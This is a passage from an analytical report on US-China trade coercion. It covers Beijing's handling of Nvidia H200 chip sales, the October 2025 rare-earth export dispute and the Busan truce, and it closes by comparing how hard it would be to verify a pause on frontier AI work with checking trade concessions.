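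Developers also lose time switching to domestic chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for training. The chip shortage also limits how much China could speed up AI development in response to a threat.

Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests it puts self-reliance ahead of reaching AGI quickly. A government that expected a decisive moment within a year or two would have good reason to take every chip on offer. Beijing may also doubt that the offer will last. Washington allowed the H20, blocked it and allowed it again within about four months, so a Chinese company that built its plans around the H200 could lose its supply just as suddenly. The lack of assurance that sales would continue made Beijing less willing to depend on American technology, even when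 Washington relaxed its controls.

### The rare-earth exchange of October 2025

The clearest test of conditional economic threats between the two countries came in a dispute over rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China produced 91 per cent of the world's refined rare earths for magnets in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

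China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. On 29 September the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, which added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much wider controls, which would have required licences for some foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with controls on critical software.

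So each government first answered pressure with more pressure. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and both moved:

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspended the October rare-earth controls for a year | Dropped the threatened 100 per cent tariff |
| Suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony | Suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year |
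| Agreed to buy American soybeans again | Halved a 20 per cent tariff linked to the fentanyl trade |
| Suspended port fees on American ships | Suspended port fees on Chinese ships |

China got slightly more of what it wanted. The United States suspended a rule that was already in force, while China suspended its October rare-earth controls, most of which had not yet taken effect. China kept its April restrictions but agreed to make licences easier to obtain, and the United States kept its core controls on AI chips. Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China in December, saying he had reached an agreement on it with Xi, but Beijing then kept most of the chips out.

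The bargain was possible partly because neither side had to give up anything permanently. Each could see whether shipments had resumed and restore its restrictions if the other cheated. A state that paused its frontier AI work would find it much harder to check whether its rival was complying, and might not be able to catch up afterward. The threats also concerned trade, and neither government asked the other to slow its AI development.

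The truce has held, but only through short extensions. In November 2026 China renewed its suspension of the October controls until 10 January 2027. American officials complained that Beijing had not fully kept its promises on rare earths and farm purchases, according to The National. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Washington announced plans later that month for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and that Beijing reserved the right to respond.

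The United States has reacted to Chinese pressure much as China reacted to the chip controls. In July 2025, three months after China's first restrictions, the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price well above the market rate. Mines and refineries take years to build, so Washington still had good reason to settle in Busan.
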